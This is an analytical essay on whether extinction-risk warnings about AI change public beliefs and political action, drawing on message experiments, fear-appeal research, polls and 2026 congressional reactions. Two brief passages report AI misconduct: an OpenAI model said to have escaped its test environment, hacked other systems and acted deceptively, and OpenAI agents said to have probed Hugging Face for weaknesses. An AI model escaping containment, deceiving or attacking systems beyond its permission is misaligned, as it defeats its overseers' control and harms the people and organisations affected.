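The argument from expert opinion, that experts give extinction a substantial probability ("e.g. 5%"), did worst. The same commenter guessed that people had started with a higher number and moved towards the experts' lower one. If so, a hedged message can backfire, because someone who vaguely fears a 20% chance may find 5% reassuring. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is a reason to think carefully before quoting a number in a hedged message.

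*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much stronger evidence because it reports randomised message tests with a control group. In three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and UK, some participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

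Reading a few headlines had modest effects in the intended direction. The experiments did not vary how certain the message sounded, so they tested a general story about existential risk rather than the book's claim.

Natasha Lennard complains that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In their second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was close to significant after correction. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in every group continued to think present harms more likely than existential ones. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results leave open whether such talk diverts the attention of regulators and funders.

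### Do warnings make people act?

Beliefs are easier to change than behaviour. The best test of behaviour seems to be a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, describes the trial. The Lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

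The index seems to be relative to the top theme, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on Manifund, the Lab had told funders that it wanted to get concerned people actively involved and would advise campaign groups. It therefore had an interest in finding a message that worked, but no obvious interest in extinction ranking last.

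The message about jobs won the American ranking but did only moderately well in the British trial, while the message about extinction lost in both. I would trust the shared result on extinction more than either study's winner. The essay also compares a PauseAI march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition of over 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is less convincing, because marching takes far more effort than signing and the Pennsylvania residents were fighting a project near their homes.

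Campaigners can combine several themes in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposed regulations. In July, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

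For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. People who had dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Engagious gives no numbers, and it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction. Even so, the July result complicates Philip Ball's suggestion that people listen to those who build the technology, since some evidently don't, at least when the builders are famous executives.

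Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, people can support safety testing or incident reports without believing that AI will cause extinction. MIRI would answer that it is not asking for these measures. Several conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is somewhat encouraging for MIRI.

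### What research on fear predicts

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested many of them, mostly about health. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, listeners first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they decide it isn't, they ignore it. Otherwise they judge their efficacy, meaning whether they can do anything about the threat. If they think they can, they deal with the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. If they think they can't, they deal with their fear instead, by denying the threat or refusing to think about it.

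Evidence on fear appeals does not support this model's prediction that the stark message will backfire badly if people hear no remedy. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they described a severe threat to which the listener was susceptible, when they explained what to do about it, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting habit. Appeals that didn't explain what to do were weaker, but the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

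If these results carry over to AI, they favour bluntness, since no threat is more severe than everyone dying. But health is an easier case. A smoker who fears cancer already accepts that cancer exists, and can stop smoking without anyone's permission. Someone who has just heard of superintelligence may doubt that the threat is real, and can't stop it alone even if convinced. To see any point in acting, she has to believe that millions of others will act too, and that rival governments will then sign a treaty and keep to it.

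Yudkowsky and Soares offer a remedy, but a person who remembers only "everyone dies" is left with a threat and no way to avert it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises people who write about AI's effects on society to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can solve it. In one large climate experiment, gloomy messages made people share more on social media but made them less willing to support planting trees. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, and those that stressed social relevance increased sharing of news articles the most. Sharing an article takes almost no effort, so it is a poor guide to whether people would do more.

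### The missing experiment

A better experiment would vary certainty, speaker and remedy separately. Participants would read either that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone or that it has a 20% chance of doing so. The warning would come from either a lifelong campaigner or someone who had just left an AI company, and it would end with no remedy, a call for mandatory safety testing or a call for an international halt. Testing every combination would take 12 versions, plus a control group that reads about something else.

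Every participant helps to answer every question in this design, so it needs fewer people than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*² people.

Detecting a small effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people reading the near-certain version and 1,570 reading the hedged one. Testing whether certainty helps one speaker more than the other takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, or roughly 12,500 in all, which is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

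The researchers should ask about salience, policy, trust and despair as well as belief. They should also offer a real petition to sign, since people often overstate what they would do. Half of each group should then read a rebuttal, because the AI Impacts result suggests that a gain can vanish once people hear the other side. A second survey a month later would show how much of the effect lasts, and reporting results separately by political party would show whether the message divides the parties.

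Online panels would still consist mostly of ordinary adults. MIRI most wants to convince legislators and their advisers, very few of whom take surveys for a small fee.

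## Did public opinion and politicians move?

National polls matter to MIRI's plan because legislators read them, even though the people who answer them can't order a halt. Most pollsters have asked about AI and extinction only once, each in their own words. Since 2023, YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans several times, in the same words, how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

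The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race was 46% in April 2023, shortly after Yudkowsky's TIME article, and 43% that November. MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36% in a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults that ended in early December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% by the end of June (YouGov, 2025).

The book went on sale in September 2025, so it can't have caused that rise. There is little sign that the earlier warnings raised concern either. Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the TIME article, even though the heads of the leading labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction during that time. Perhaps the fear faded as people got used to chatbots. Whatever the reason, campaigners shouldn't assume that a burst of attention will last.

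These changes are also small relative to the uncertainty. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7 points, and the rise from 37% to 43% is barely larger than that. "Concerned" is also vague, since people might be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because they would mind it a great deal even though they think it very unlikely.

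### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

Concern about AI ending humanity rose much more among liberals than the average suggests. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A group of 350 people within a poll has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the conservatives' one-point drop could easily be chance, but the liberals' 19-point rise is far too large to be.

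Partisan division is one way a message can backfire, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, which is what campaigners wanted. Conservatives haven't rejected the warning, and are about as worried as they were in 2023. But they lived through the same three years of AI progress and heard the same warnings as liberals, so something may have cancelled the effect on them.

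The change of president is an obvious possible explanation for the partisan gap. Donald Trump has championed AI development and played down the fears, which gives Democrats a reason unrelated to superintelligence to distrust AI, and gives Republicans a reason to worry less. The timing fits, though nobody has tested whether Trump is the reason. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reported a YouGov poll of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Democrats were still the more trusting party in late 2024, when 56% of them had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, against 45% of Republicans. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology"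 ending the human race, rather than AI in particular, and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

The partisan gap matters more for the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want than for ordinary regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so it can't pass with one party's votes. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats for coordinating and six in ten Republicans for acting alone. Conservative men in Engagious's focus groups did back a binding agreement, but they had just heard a long script about the danger.

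### Believing it without voting on it

Convincing people that AI could end humanity does little for a campaign if it doesn't affect how anyone votes. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of all voters said extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

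If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it but don't put AI in their top two issues, then about 2% expect it and do put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Another 4% of voters put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is roughly 5% of the other 73%. Both figures are imprecise because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether someone treats AI as a leading issue. If a campaign raised the share who expect extinction from 27% to 40%, and the new believers behaved like the old ones, the share of voters who put AI in their top two would rise by less than half a percentage point.

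Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. As evidence, they say voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which AI has affected most. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make people care about AI in the same way.

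SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the same gap between people's fear of AI and their everyday use of it. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

AI gained more importance among voters over the past year than any other issue, according to Blue Rose Research data cited in *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (Tharp, 2026). It still ranked 29th among the issues that matter to them, well behind the cost of living, the economy and political corruption.

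### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had helped train models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. His thread passed 170 million views. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

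Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, issued statements in the next 48 hours, many of which Tharp lists. Bernie Sanders promised to introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, and Michael Bennet revived his proposal for an independent agency to regulate big technology companies. Chuck Schumer, who had asked a room of people for their p(doom) three years earlier, called for a briefing for the whole Senate. House Democrats demanded that Speaker Mike Johnson cancel the recess. Barack Obama told donors that AI regulation should be central to the Democrats' agenda if they won the House.

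Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay asking the leading American AI developers to slow down together, and fellow AI executives Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the government had mandatory safeguards and testing. That is much less than Sanders asked for, and most other proposals were also closer to Van Hollen's than to a halt.

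Republican leaders mostly resisted. Johnson said on CNN that any action by Congress would hand the race to China. Ted Cruz, half joking, said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thought the companies should regulate themselves, and Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Neither Johnson's nor Cruz's answer depends on the danger being imaginary, so a more carefully hedged warning would have met the same objection about China. Cruz had also raised China against SB 1047, which Soares had taken as a sign that politicians didn't yet know the subject was extinction. But Cruz was still raising China in September 2026, when politicians had certainly heard the extinction warning.

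By the following Monday, only a handful of Senate candidates in battleground states had mentioned Coxon or AI safety. One of them, Jon Ossoff of Georgia, told a rally that "we were warned again of existential risk to the human species". Tharp counted 26 candidates in 13 fairly close races and found that six listed AI as an issue on their websites, while three more mentioned only data centres. Congress reacted to the news, but most candidates stuck to what their voters were asking about, which makes sense if voters rank AI 29th.

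### What the polls found afterwards

Politico was running a poll by 13 September, five days after Coxon's thread. It found that 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about human survival. The questions in these polls were too different from the one that produced the 27% figure in early June to show that belief had more than doubled over the summer.

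| Pollster and date | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 26% moderate, 20% significant, 17% almost certain |
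| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 35% somewhat concerned, 38% very concerned |

The 17% who chose "almost certain" come closest to agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares, though some of them may only be almost certain that AI *could* kill everyone, not that it will. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, noted that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give this answer. More Harris voters (70%) than Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties may disagree less about whether AI could kill everyone than about how serious its risks are overall, including those to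 jobs, children and power bills.

Where pollsters asked nearly the same thing before and after Coxon resigned, the answers hardly changed. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In October, 64% did in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The AP poll had far fewer undecided people, so the comparison isn't exact. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm in March (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026) and 53% in September. In December 2025, eight in ten voters had already told Fox News that they preferred careful development to rapid advancement (Balara,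 *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

The public seems to have been uneasy for months, and the people who changed in September were mainly politicians and journalists. This is encouraging for MIRI in one way, since officials can apparently change their tone in two days without waiting for voters.

Polls show less support for stopping AI development than for slowing it. When Politico offered two options, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the support for a pause in Politico's poll probably came from people who would prefer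 a slowdown but weren't offered one. Quinnipiac's option of stopping until safety can be evaluated is also a milder demand than MIRI's.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so people can think a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it.

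Throughout, people also worried about harms from AI other than extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. About eight in ten people in the AP poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

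### The midterms and the bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, and that the issues they raised were lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and the pro-safety groups did well. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

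By 4 December, according to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

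These go well beyond SB 1047's annual reports. Soares could cite a regulator that can refuse a release as a gain from asking for more. It still falls far short of the draft treaty, and Sanders's promised ban was not one of the three.

### How much of this did the book do?

Some of the political attention can be credited directly to the book. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, eight months before Coxon resigned, so at least one legislator had noticed it by then. Sanders's call to ban superintelligence also resembles the book's remedy, but Yudkowsky and Soares weren't the only people asking for something like it. Within weeks of the book's publication, the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, released Bryson Gillette's national survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which just under two thirds of adults backed a pause until developers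 could prove that advanced AI was safe.

The book can't have moved the polls much just by persuading its readers. One percentage point of American adults is more than 2.6 million people, so even if a million of them had read the book and all had changed their minds, national concern would have risen by less than half a point. Any larger effect must have come indirectly, through interviews, videos, reviews and conversations in congressional offices, and no pollster has tried to trace it.

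The warning that did alarm Washington came from people inside the industry, who described the danger as a possibility. This suggests that a warning can cause alarm there without claiming near certainty. It doesn't show that hedging works better, because Coxon differed from Yudkowsky in much more than his confidence. He had just given up his job, knew the companies from inside, and spoke eight weeks before an election.

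Being an insider isn't a full explanation either. Tharp notes that at least four others had quit and warned the public in the previous few years with little effect, and he doesn't claim to know why this time was different. AI had become far more capable since then, and it had misbehaved in ways people could picture, as in the OpenAI escape that won over sceptics in Engagious's August focus groups. In the week after Coxon's thread, The Express Tribune also carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A legislator who had laughed at the book in 2025 now had reasons to take the risk seriously that were unrelated to the book.

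Yudkowsky and Soares might still have prepared some aides to respond to Coxon. An aide who had read their book, or met them, would have known what Coxon was talking about and had a policy ready. The same could be true of someone who had only read the hedged statement from 2023. The book, the incidents, the better models and the change of president all came within two years in one country, and there is no comparable country without the book from which to estimate its effect.
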